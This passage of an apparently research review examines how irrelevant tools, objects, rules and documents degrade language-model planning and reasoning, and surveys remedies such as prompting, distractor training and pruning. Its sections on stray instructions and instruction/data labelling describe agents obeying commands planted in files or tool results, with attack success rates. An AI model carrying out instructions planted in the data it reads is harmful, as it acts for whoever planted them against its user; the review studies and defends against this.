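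| InternVL3.5-30B | 12.0 → 8.9 | −3.1 | 78 | 60.0 → 57.9 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 30.7 → 29.7 | −1.0 | 73 | 74.0 → 75.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 32.7 → 31.2 | −1.5 | 108 | 72.0 → 72.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 16.0 → 12.7 | −3.3 | 97 | 64.0 → 67.7 | +3.7 |

GPT-5's drop in score on whole plans is much too large to be due to chance, and the drops for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably are too. Most of the smaller changes could be noise, since each setting has only 150 underlying tasks. The weaker models' scores on whole plans were already low, so they could not fall much. Qwen3VL-32B used unneeded tools almost as often as GPT-5, but its score fell only 1.5 points, presumably because most of its plans were already wrong.

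Using the wrong tools can't explain all of GPT-5's loss. Even if each of the 115 uses had ruined a different, otherwise correct plan, they would account for only about 15 points (115 / 750), leaving about seven unexplained. The extra tools may have made it harder to choose among the useful ones, or the longer list may have hurt performance by itself. A version with the same number of tools from an unrelated field would help separate these causes.

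Most of GPT-5's drop in accuracy came with the first two extra tools. It got 62% of whole plans right with two extra tools and 50% with ten. Claude's score instead rose from 58.0% with four extra tools to 74.5% with six, which suggests that the particular tools matter or that the language model judging the plans was inconsistent.

Scores may fall further on whole plans than in the step-by-step setting simply because whole plans contain more choices. In the step-by-step setting, GPT-5 kept about 92% of its original score (78.7 / 85.3). If every choice in a longer plan carried the same risk, four choices would leave it with about 72% of its original score (0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72), about the same share as it kept on whole plans (55.4 / 77.3 ≈ 0.72). By this rough calculation, GPT-5 need not be more distractible at each step when it writes a whole plan.

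The verdict on each plan also combines whether it achieves the goal with whether it does anything unnecessary, which TAB treats separately. Checking a seat map before booking a flight, for example, wastes a step but does no harm. Counting such steps separately would show how many of the plans marked incorrect would still have achieved the goal.

### When distractors only slow the agent down

Distractors can also slow down agents that complete every task. Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared three ways of organising an agent built on GPT-4o: a single agent that plans, acts and keeps track of what has happened; a planner and an executor that share a memory; and a design that separates planning, execution and memory. The tasks came from MCP-Bench, which Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed to test agents on realistic jobs that require several tools.

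All three designs completed every task with 6 to 25 distractors present at once, but they took longer as the number grew:

| Design | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71 seconds | 231 seconds | 3.24 times |
| Planner and executor with shared memory | 108 seconds | 244 seconds | 2.26 times |
| Fully separated | 189 seconds | 260 seconds | 1.38 times |

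Sompalle concludes that separating the roles works better with many distractors, because the planner doesn't have to reread all the tool output. The fully separated design slowed down less as distractors increased, but it was still the slowest of the three designs with 25 distractors. If its time and the single agent's time kept rising in a straight line, it would become faster than the single agent at about 31 distractors, which is beyond the range tested.

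The single agent also scored higher on the quality of its work when there were few distractors. On a ten-point scale, it got 8.08 for giving tools the right settings, compared with 7.12 for the fully separated design. The two scored almost the same for overall planning effectiveness, at 4.77 and 4.63. Each combination of design and number of distractors was tested on only 15 tasks. No run was free of distractors, so the study can't show how much the first six lowered performance.

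### Text that an agent should follow

An agent that ignored all the text it finds would avoid every stray instruction but also miss the cues. Mavali and colleagues showed this with a filter that removes instructions from text before the agent reads it. With the filter, GPT-5.4 mini carried out the distractor in 3% of runs, down from 65%. However, it completed only 1% of tasks, down from 36%, because the filter also deleted the cues.

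A more selective agent might follow text it finds during a task only when that text fills a gap in the user's request. This works for the damaged database, where the text about the total number of records fills a gap and the text about saving the kernel version adds a new task. But the agent must correctly judge what the user's goal requires, and a distractor presented as helping with that goal can mislead it.

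The rule also fails for some instructions that the agent should follow. Software projects often include context files with instructions for coding agents, such as to run a formatting program before saving any changes. If a user asks the agent to fix a bug, the fix will work without formatting, so the instruction looks irrelevant by the removal test. But the people who run the project still want it followed, and the user probably does too. The agent therefore has to consider who wrote the instruction and whether that person has a say in the task.

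Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned instructions from context files into automatic checks and ran them on the changes that coding agents made. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. An agent can thus skip a rule that the project's owners wrote for it and, on the same job, carry out a request that nobody meant it to read.

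## Why do irrelevant items mislead a model?

Irrelevant items probably mislead models for more than one reason. An agent that saves a kernel version because of a stray comment has read the comment correctly, but a model that plans a route through a grey ball has missed a line of its prompt. Four explanations have some support, and they differ on what should worsen the harm and whether more reasoning should help.

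| Explanation | The harm should grow with | Longer reasoning should |
|---|---|---|
| Thin attention: many items compete for a fixed amount of attention | The number of items | Help, if it repeats the relevant facts |
| Confusion: the model mistakes one item for another | Resemblance to what the task needs | Help, if the model compares the items again |
| Presumed relevance: the model expects to use everything in the prompt | Hints that an item matters | Hurt, because the model has longer to find a use for the item |
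| Accumulated errors: every item needs a check, and any check can fail | The number of checks | Help if it repeats checks, hurt if it adds new ones |

### Thin attention

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head scores the tokens before it by how well they match, then takes a weighted average of the information they carry. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

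weight of item i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all items)

The weights always add up to 1, so each new item takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one relevant item scores 4 points higher than each of n equal distractors. Its weight is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + n) ≈ 54.6 / (54.6 + n)

which is 0.85 with 10 distractors, 0.35 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. Even with 1,000 distractors, the relevant item gets about 55 times as much weight as any one of them, but together they get 95%.

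Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every item's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item in sets that size, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

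A real network can avoid this in several ways. The simplest is a bigger gap between the scores. With a gap of 10 instead of 4, the relevant item gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 distractors. When Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged about 6, but it reached almost 33 in one head. A few heads with large gaps may be enough, even if the rest spread their attention widely. Earlier layers can also mark items as irrelevant, so that later layers give them low scores.

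Thin attention doesn't always damage a head's output either. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a layer can filter out what irrelevant tokens contribute, and a later rescaling step can restore the strength of the relevant information that remains. A model that reasons in writing can also repeat the relevant fact. Among 1,000 distractors, ten copies with the same score would together get 35% of the attention weight, instead of the 5% a single copy would get.

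Very sharp attention can also mislead a model, because a single prominent distractor can then do as much harm as many less prominent ones. *SSA* (2025) describes an attention layer that gave nearly all its weight to the value 70 in a sequence and almost none to the numbers that determined the answer.

### Ten thousand documents

The best evidence that thinly spread attention does harm comes from a search task. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and give the code of the one that answers a question. At the layer where the model begins to select a code, the right document supplied 0.91 of the attention output when there were 500 documents, but 0.01 when there were 10,000. The total output was only about a third weaker, so information from the wrong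 documents had mostly replaced information from the right one.

One change sharpens attention by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents. The other lets only the 256 most promising documents through to the later layers. The table shows how often the model chose the right document with these changes, compared with a conventional search system that scores each document separately.

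| System | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| With sharper attention | 95.5% | 16.5% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| With a shortlist of 256 | 96.0% | 18.8% | 98.2% | 78.5% |
| Separate scoring | 95.5% | 20.2% | 99.0% | 79.5% |

Separate scoring lost 75 points on MS MARCO, probably because the larger collection contains many more documents chosen for their resemblance to the right one. Thin attention can't explain this loss, because documents don't compete for attention when a system scores them separately. The similar documents may also cause most of the language model's loss on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, thin attention was probably the language model's main problem. The model lost almost all its accuracy there, while separate scoring lost only about 20 points, and sharper attention recovered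 more than half of the model's loss.

The model is tiny by current standards and had trained on collections of only 256 documents. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model without special training for the task, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO, but Gollapudi and colleagues could not examine its internals to find out why.

A room with 180 objects is a much smaller problem. Two results from the tests with rules and padding also limit how much thinly spread attention can explain. Irrelevant rules did far more harm than filler of the same length, although filler also competes for attention. In tests by Du and colleagues, models lost accuracy even when they could not attend to the padding.

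### Confusion

Filler may do little harm because it looks nothing like the problem, so attention heads give it low scores. If so, resemblance matters more than the number of items. *Lost in the Noise* found that models reasoned longer and were less accurate when distractors were more similar to the question, which fits this idea. The researchers sorted the pairs of question and distractor into five groups by similarity, which they measured with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

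The groups may differ in more than their similarity to the question. They combine random documents, random conversations and distractors designed to look helpful, many of them written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was told to make the problem harder. The designed distractors probably make up most of the most similar groups. They also lowered nearly every model's average score the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with them, but only to 70.8 with random documents. But random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 72.4 to 54.1, so a distractor can greatly reduce a model's score without resembling the question.

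In another test, the researchers mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length fixed. Mixtures did more harm than any single kind. Since the length was fixed, it can't explain this. Resemblance alone can't either, because a mixture contains less look-alike text than a prompt whose distractors are all look-alikes.

They also examined attention directly in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They asked it trivial questions, such as how many animals you have if you have a cat and a dog, and added a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. When the model answered wrongly, it had paid much more attention to the added sentence than when it answered correctly. This suggests that the added sentence drew the model's attention, rather than the model spreading its attention evenly over everything.

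A model's attention to the animals' weights doesn't show that the attention caused the mistakes. A model that has already started calculating with the weights will naturally keep attending to them. The researchers point out that a model may also attend to a sentence in order to rule it out. To test whether attention caused the mistakes, they would need to reduce it artificially and see whether the answers improved.

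Gupta and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, in which arithmetic problems that shared the target's setting did more harm than other problems of about the same length. The robots that reached for an orange instead of orange juice also fit this explanation. It works less well for the agent that saved the kernel version, because that agent had not mistaken the request for anything else.

### Presumed relevance

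People usually mention things because they matter, and school arithmetic problems usually contain only the numbers the pupil needs. A model trained on such text may therefore learn to treat everything in a prompt as relevant. This would explain why a model subtracted Lucy's mother's rent from Lucy's bank balance.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this habit. It introduced the counting questions that the attention analysis later used. Each question has one to five distractors, and the correct answer is always two. In their written reasoning, models tried to find a use for all the information they were given. Sometimes they considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and answered incorrectly.

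Another test made simple questions look like famous puzzles. One prompt gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, to which the answer is one. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. Accuracy tended to rise, especially for OpenAI's o3, when the prompt also contained other mathematical distractors, probably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

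This result is hard to explain by thin attention or accumulated errors, because both predict that extra items should make performance worse. It supports a slightly different version of presumed relevance, in which the model infers the question from familiar wording. A model could do this without treating every fact in the prompt as necessary.

An irrelevant conversation may cause a similar mistake. *Lost in the Noise* normally places the question after the distractors. When an irrelevant conversation came after the question instead, models tended to answer the last message in it, which would be correct in an ordinary chat.

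Context can also make an irrelevant item seem more credible. Mavali and colleagues' agents followed fewer stray requests when no useful cue appeared beside them. In Chatziveroglou and colleagues' test, the prompt said that the irrelevant documents might be useful, so it was reasonable for the model to try to use them. None of these experiments shows that the habit of using irrelevant items comes from training data, so its origin is still uncertain.

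### Accumulated errors

A model can also fail without any distraction, simply because it has a lot to check. If each check has a 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance that every check succeeds is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90 for 20 checks

0.995¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.41 for 180 checks

The model attends fully to every item and has no tendency to use the wrong ones. Checking every item twice would help a great deal. If the second check independently caught all but 0.5% of the mistakes, 180 items would go through without an error more than 99% of the time.

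The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the plan, which is often false on a grid, where overlooking a ball far from the route does no harm. In the largest rooms with a nearly direct route, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 91% of the time with 120 to 180 objects listed. If each object had added a 0.5% risk of failure, the model would have succeeded at most about 55% of the time.

Errors matter more when something blocks the obvious route. The models seem to test one corridor after another, so each blocked corridor is one they could accept by mistake. If a model misses a blockage 10% of the time and has to reject five corridors before it finds a clear one, it will reject all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Accumulated errors may therefore explain much of the harm from obstacles, but less of the harm from objects off the route.

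Unneeded tools are a better test of whether distractors cause errors to accumulate, because a model can wrongly include any of them in its plan. If errors simply accumulated, each extra tool should lower the model's score by about the same amount. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the first two extra tools caused most of the drop in GPT-5's score on whole plans, though the experiment had only 150 tasks, so this could be chance.

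Chatziveroglou and colleagues also expected errors to build up. They predicted that irrelevant text would do more harm to arithmetic problems with more reasoning steps, but the harm was roughly the same however many steps a problem needed. This is weak evidence against the explanation that errors build up, because problems with more steps do not contain more irrelevant text to check, and few of their problems needed many steps.

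### Does longer reasoning help?

OpenAI's o1-preview reasons at length before answering. In the same study, the irrelevant documents lowered its score by only 3.6 points, or two problems out of 56, while GPT-4o's score fell by 62.5 points, or 35 problems. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two models were trained differently, so o1-preview's longer reasoning may not be the cause.

Comparing one model with and without reasoning avoids this problem. In Zheng and colleagues' logic problems, irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by far fewer points with high reasoning effort than without reasoning. But adding 20 of these rules cut its odds of success by almost the same factor, about 1.9 with reasoning and 1.8 without. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more accurate overall, but not clearly more resistant to irrelevant rules.

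*Lost in the Noise* found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark in the analysis when look-alike distractors were present. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. The researchers generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the result with distractors, because each length group contains one answer to every question.

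The longer output could still be a result of the confusion rather than its cause. A model that has already made a mistake may write more as it works through the mistake.

To find out whether long reasoning causes errors, researchers have to control its length. Gema and colleagues asked models to use different amounts of reasoning, and they also sorted answers by length when models were not told how much to reason. Without such instructions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on counting questions with five distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. There was no such decline when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Confusion may therefore have led to most of the long answers, although the requests changed the length of the reasoning only modestly, so the test could have missed a smaller effect of length on accuracy.

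Claude Opus 4, by contrast, answered nearly all the counting questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, including when the researchers had asked for longer reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that the additional reasoning caused errors. The instructions may also have contributed, since telling a model to "think harder" about a trivial question implies that the question isn't trivial.

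The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the model and the distractor. When the distractors were pieces of computer code, asking for more reasoning made o3 more accurate but made Opus less accurate. On GSM-IC, where the distractor is a single sentence, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

In another of Gema and colleagues' tasks, Opus had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict grades poorly. This fits presumed relevance, because the model had more time to find reasons why each fact might matter. The shift largely disappeared when the prompt included examples of other students and their grades.

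Longer reasoning can also hurt performance when there are no distractors. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on logic puzzles when the researchers asked it to reason for longer, including on the largest puzzles, which contained no distracting clues.

A more direct test would stop a model at several points in the same piece of reasoning and ask for an answer each time. If the answer was right early on and wrong later, the later reasoning changed it. If it was wrong from the start, the extra length did not cause the error.

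### The flanker task

Psychologists have used the flanker task to study a similar problem in people. In one version, a person sees a row of letters such as HHSHH and must say whether the middle letter is an H or an S. *Attention focused on memory* describes how people respond faster and make fewer mistakes when the surrounding letters, called flankers, call for the same response as the middle letter or are further away from it. According to *Extending the study of visual attention to a multisensory world*, the original experiment always showed the target letter in the same place so that people would not need to search for it.

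The flanker task helps separate these explanations because matching and conflicting rows contain the same number of letters. Attention spread too thin and accumulated errors would affect both kinds of row about equally, while confusion between the target and the flankers should hurt performance more when they conflict.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a written version to six open models. The models were nearly perfect when the flankers matched, but only about 40% to 60% correct when they conflicted. People usually score 93% to 96% on conflicting rows. With two possible responses, the models were doing little better than guessing. However, they may have had trouble working out which letter was in the middle. If so, they could still get the matching rows right by reading any letter.

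*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with published results for people. Conflicting flankers, which are irrelevant items beside the target that suggest a different answer, raised the error rate by 5.9 percentage points in people and 12.5 in models, but the gap between the two could be due to chance. Many models did no better than guessing even when the flankers matched the target, so conflict could hardly lower their scores. Among the 18 models that did better than guessing with matching flankers, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 points more than it did in people.

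Hou and colleagues also used a written Stroop task, in which the model has to name a colour and ignore a colour word. When the two conflicted, models were right 56% of the time and people 93%. The models gave the conflicting word in 38% of these trials, or about five out of six of their errors. This fits the confusion explanation, which predicts that wrong answers will usually be the distractor rather than random choices.

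The comparison with people is loose. No people took these written versions of the tasks, and people normally work under time pressure, which the models did not have, though de Langis and colleagues did not let their models reason in writing, and most of the models in *CogBattery* also answered directly. Conflicting flankers mainly slow people down. The nearest equivalent in a model may be the extra reasoning it writes when a distractor resembles the question.

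### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Irrelevant rules would suit such an experiment better than objects, because a model can wrongly apply any of them. The experimenter could start with the red-ball room, without the grey ball, and add 20 rules that never apply, such as "if the lift is out of order, the agent may not turn left". There is no lift in the room. Each of the following changes would test one or two of the explanations:

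- **More rules:** 180 rules of the same kind instead of 20. Thin attention and accumulated errors both predict lower success.
- **One rule at a time:** the model judges each of the 180 rules in a separate prompt, then plans using only the rules it thinks apply. It still has 180 checks to make, but the rules no longer compete for attention. Thin attention predicts that success will recover, and accumulated errors predicts that it won't.
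- **Closer rules:** 20 rules of the same length that mention balls, colours and directions in the room but still never apply. Confusion predicts lower success.
- **A different introduction:** the original 20 rules, with a sentence explaining that the list covers the whole building and that many of the rules will not matter in this room. Presumed relevance predicts higher success than with a neutral sentence of the same length.

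Having the model judge the rules one at a time would also show how often it misjudges a single rule. If it wrongly applied 0.5% of the rules, and each mistake spoiled the plan, it would succeed only 41% of the time with 180 rules. If it did much worse than that with all the rules in one prompt, putting them together must have done additional harm. A much higher score would mean that the model was not checking the rules one by one, perhaps because it could dismiss every rule about the lift at once.

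## What reduces the effect?

A developer who wants a model to cope better with irrelevant items can change the prompt, train the model, remove the items before planning starts, or hand the planning to another program. Something still has to determine which items matter:

| Where the remedy acts | What changes | What determines relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording, the examples or the number of answers | The model, while it solves the task |
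| Training | The model itself | The retrained model, or labels in the prompt |
| Before planning | The list of objects or actions | A scoring program or another language model |
| Handing over | The model only describes the task | A classical planner's search |

A remedy reduces distraction only if it narrows the gap in success rate between tasks with and without distractors. Suppose a new prompt raises success from 60% to 70% with distractors and from 80% to 90% without them. The model is better at the tasks, but it is just as distractible because the gap is still 20 percentage points.

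### Changing the prompt

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies on GSM-IC in 2023. They told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". They also put a distractor into the worked example, so that a problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples mentioned Liz's peaches and the solution ignored them. Finally, they drew 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one, a method called self-consistency. These are the results for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting:

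| Prompt | Modified problems solved | Originals solved in every modified version |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72.4% | 6% |
| Instruction to ignore | 77.8% | 15% |
| Distractor in the example | 76.8% | 14% |
| Both | 78.1% | 17% |
| Majority of 20 answers | 88.1% | 30% |

The irrelevant sentences had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered about a quarter of that loss. The instruction barely lengthens the prompt, and neither it nor the new example changed accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems by more than 1.5 points. Using four worked examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but slightly lowered it on modified problems with more than two steps.

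Voting helped far more but required 20 times as many answers. It narrowed the gap between original and modified problems from 22.6 points to 7.9, while raising the score on the originals by only one point, to 96%. With the prompt that had no worked example, voting raised scores by 35 points on the modified problems and 32 on the originals, so most of the gain came from better arithmetic rather than less distraction.

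Voting suits arithmetic better than planning because it relies on right answers matching while wrong ones vary. In the red-ball room with the grey ball in the way, going round either side takes six actions, so two correct plans can split the vote. A planning system could instead run each plan in a simulator and keep one that works. In Shi and colleagues' test, at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so a reliable checker could almost always have found a correct one.

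Newer evidence on prompting is less encouraging. *Lost in the Noise* tested a prompt designed to help models find and use the right material in a long text. Across three models and three kinds of distractor, the average score rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, usually by about two points or less. The largest rise, from 6.3 to 14.4, is misleading because the average is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores, and one tool-use score had risen from 0.8 to 3.5.

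The researchers also tried three methods that rewrite the prompt or keep organised notes for the model. These helped little and sometimes discarded information that the task needed. A language model does the rewriting and note-keeping, so distractors can mislead it too. The researchers tested a different prompt from the plain instruction to ignore irrelevant material, so their results don't show that this instruction has stopped working.

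### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 of their arithmetic problems, which needed up to 15 steps. They compared training on problems without distractors to training on problems with light, medium, heavy or mixed distraction. For two-step problems, light meant at most two distractors and heavy meant at least five. The table shows step accuracy.

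| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Gap in points | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 46 | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 3 | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 4 | 7.2% |
| Heavy | 82.3% | 78.0% | 4 | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 5 | 15.3% |

Training with heavy distraction removed about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between clean and distracting problems without lowering accuracy on clean ones. This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can reduce distraction itself, because the clean and distracting versions have the same solutions. Training with light distraction left an even smaller gap, but only because accuracy on clean problems fell by 15 points. It isn't clear why only light distraction lowered accuracy on clean problems.

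The training and test problems came from the same program and used the same sentence patterns. The model may have learned how to find the relevant sentences in this kind of problem, which would not necessarily help it with planning tasks set in a kitchen or a grid world. On problems longer than those in training, the best version solved fewer than 20%. It solved only slightly more without distractors (19.9%), so solution length was the main difficulty there.

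Yang and colleagues then added a search in which the model proposes several next steps, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones. They trained the scoring model on correct solutions and on solutions to which they had added irrelevant quantities or arithmetic mistakes. On the longer problems, the search raised accuracy from 7.2% to 13.5% for the model trained on medium distraction and from 18.6% to 24.2% for the model trained on heavy distraction. Within the training range, the gains were between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points.

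Much of the gain on longer problems can't have come from reducing distraction. The model trained on heavy distraction solved 24.2% of problems with distractors when it used the search, but only 19.9% of problems without distractors when it didn't. The search probably also caught ordinary arithmetic mistakes, which would help on any problem. It also takes more computation, because the model writes several versions of each step and a second model scores them.

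### Rewarding the model for finding what matters

Training on examples worked much less well in *Lost in the Noise*, where the test tasks differed from the training data. It lowered the average score in eight of nine comparisons, which the researchers attributed to the models losing abilities they already had. Reinforcement learning did better. Its basic form rewards a model when its final answer is right, even if the model reached it by luck or from memory.

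The researchers therefore added what they call a rationale-aware reward. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked passage. A judge model compares this passage with a reference and gives a reward if they match. These are the average scores with distractors designed to look helpful:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the passage |
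|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The extra reward added about two points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. The largest reported gain from the combined rewards is from 35.7 to 55.5, for Qwen3-4B with random documents. However, the 11 scores printed for that case have a harmonic mean of 44.7, so the true gain is probably about nine points rather than 20.

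The share of reasoning that followed distractors fell during training, which suggests that the method reduces distraction. But the researchers say that it also improved performance without distractors, so the gains above don't come only from reduced distraction. The method needs training examples in which the useful information is already known. For a grid world, a solver could supply this information by listing the objects that affect the shortest plan.

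### Labelling instructions and data

Irrelevant instructions are a different problem, because a model usually receives instructions and data as one stretch of text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) gives each instruction and piece of data its own label. A separate block in the prompt states which instruction the model should carry out and which data it should use. The model is meant to read anything the block lists as data, not carry it out, even if it is worded as a command.

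To teach two small Granite models this format, the researchers added one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to ordinary training examples. The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that chose which instruction to follow by its position or commanding tone would often be wrong. These variants made up only about 1% of the training text. The rest included 130,000 examples of attacks, and the models were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

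For the smaller model, the success rate of attacks hidden in data fell from 100% to 0.1% on a test with instructions planted in ordinary text, and from 99.2% to 5.6% on a test with instructions planted in the results of an agent's tools. The larger model improved similarly. Attacks from the user still succeeded more than 60% of the time against both models, because no label distinguishes a user's bad instructions from good ones.

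The evidence on harmless distractors is weaker. Shbita and colleagues found that distractors received 6% of the attention at one of the smaller model's later layers, compared with 35% in a conventionally trained version. But the conventional model was given the same labelled prompts without having been trained on the labels, so it had little chance of identifying which instruction to follow. A fairer comparison would give each model the format it was trained on and count completed tasks.

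The labels make prompts 7% to 15% longer. The smaller model's average score on general abilities did not change, while the larger model's fell from 74.2 to 72.8, with the largest loss in mathematics.

This method leaves part of the judgement to whoever writes the block. In Mavali and colleagues' database task, the software could label the whole file as data. The model could then use the fact that there should be 11 records without obeying the request to save the kernel version. But a coding agent would also have to disregard a project's formatting rules, unless the software had labelled the file containing them as an instruction.

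### Removing objects before planning

A program can also remove irrelevant objects before the planner sees them, as Booker and colleagues did with their short lists of kitchen objects, but it may remove something the plan needs. To reduce this risk, Silver and colleagues let the program add objects back. They train a graph neural network, which processes objects together with the relations between them, to predict how important each object is for finding a plan. A planner first tries the task with only the objects that score above a threshold. If it finds no plan, or its plan does not work in the full task, the program lowers the threshold and tries again.

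Suppose that the red ball is behind a locked red door, and the mission is still "go to the red ball". The agent's side of the door also contains two keys and a grey ball. The scores here are invented:

| Object | Importance |
|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.99 |
| Red door | 0.92 |
| Red key | 0.70 |
| Blue key | 0.68 |
| Grey ball | 0.25 |

The threshold starts at 0.9, and the program multiplies it by 0.9 after each failure. On the first attempt, the planner has the red ball and the door but no key. The door can't open, so the reduced task has no solution, although the full task is easy. Thresholds of 0.81 and 0.73 add no objects. At 0.66, the program adds both keys, and the planner can pick up the red key, unlock the door and go to the ball. The blue key is unnecessary but does little harm.

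The program still has to test this plan in the full task. If the grey ball is in the doorway, the agent will walk into it, and the program has to keep lowering the threshold until it restores the grey ball too. Because the program eventually restores every object, this method can solve any task the planner could solve without pruning, given enough time. In the worst case, it takes longer than planning with every object from the start.

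This method relies on the planner reporting that the reduced task has no solution. A classical planner can do this, but a language model might not. GPT-4 hardly ever identified goals as unreachable in Aghzal and colleagues' grids. A language model used as the planner might instead write a plan that opens the door without a key, and a simulator or another checker would have to reject that plan before the program would restore anything.

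*Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025) looks for missing objects more directly. It solves an easier version of the task, with some rules relaxed, then restores the objects that appear in the rough plan. Which objects it restores depends on which rules are relaxed. The red key would be restored if the relaxed rules let the agent walk through other objects but kept the locks, but not if they also removed the locks. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns pruning and planning together, because one missing object can make a task unsolvable.

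### Letting a language model do the pruning

A trained scoring network needs examples from similar tasks. *Scalable Task Planning via Large Language Models and Structured World Representations* (Pérez-Dattari, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model's existing knowledge of households. The model chooses from broad categories, such as electronics or food, then from narrower ones, until it reaches individual objects. It then checks what those objects are connected to. If the task is to put a banana on the table and the banana is in a container in the fridge, this step can add the container and then the fridge.

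Tests of the method used simulated homes with about 280 objects each. Some tasks combined up to five goals, such as putting a beer on the table and a chicken in the microwave. The table shows how many objects GPT-4o kept when it kept everything necessary, and how well two planners then performed. The second planner, Monte Carlo tree search, tries many possible sequences of actions.

| Goals in the task | Objects needed | Objects kept | GPT-4o's success | Tree search's success |
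|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 85% | 45% |
| 5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 73% | 0% |

Without pruning, the tree search solved no tasks, even with one goal. Pruning's effect on GPT-4o's own planning is unknown, because the researchers considered running GPT-4o with the full list too expensive. Pruning failed in 10% to 20% of tasks with GPT-4o and in 23% to 60% with GPT-3.5, mostly because a necessary object was missing. The success rates in the table exclude these failures. If pruning fails in 20% of tasks and planning succeeds in 73% of the rest, the whole system succeeds in about 58% of tasks.

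The method could also leave out the key to the red door. Its second step follows recorded connections, so it would find the key if the map recorded which door the key opens. If the map recorded only that the key was on a shelf, no connection would link the door to the key. The model would then have to include the key in the first step, before it had any information about whether the door was locked.

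A simple safeguard against removing something the plan needs is to keep everything the goal mentions, as the prompt in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) does. That would keep a red ball named in the goal, but not a key that the plan needs and the goal doesn't mention. *UniDomain* (2025) has a more useful safeguard. It removes facts and actions that seem irrelevant before a model writes the formal problem, then restores the full set of actions for the planner. The model has less to read, and the planner can still use an action that was removed by mistake.

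Zhuo, Chen and Pan (2024), in *On the Roles of LLMs in Planning*, found that whether pruning helps depends on the model that does it. They had a language model choose which actions the planner Graphplan should consider, and removed fewer actions on later attempts if Graphplan found no plan. Across ten domains with ten problems each, Graphplan solved 79% of the problems by itself, 100% with GPT-4 and 33% with GPT-3.5. Graphplan's failures by itself came from task files that the researchers had deliberately damaged, so GPT-4's advantage came partly from guessing the missing information. The method was supposed to restore actions that GPT-3.5 had wrongly removed, but limits on the search and the length of the plan may have stopped it before it could.

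When pruning worked and GPT-4 also ranked the remaining options, the number of search steps on parcel delivery problems fell from about 1.26 million to 59. But Zhuo and colleagues call the removal of necessary actions the greatest risk, and found that GPT-4 removed them more often in the later stages of long plans.

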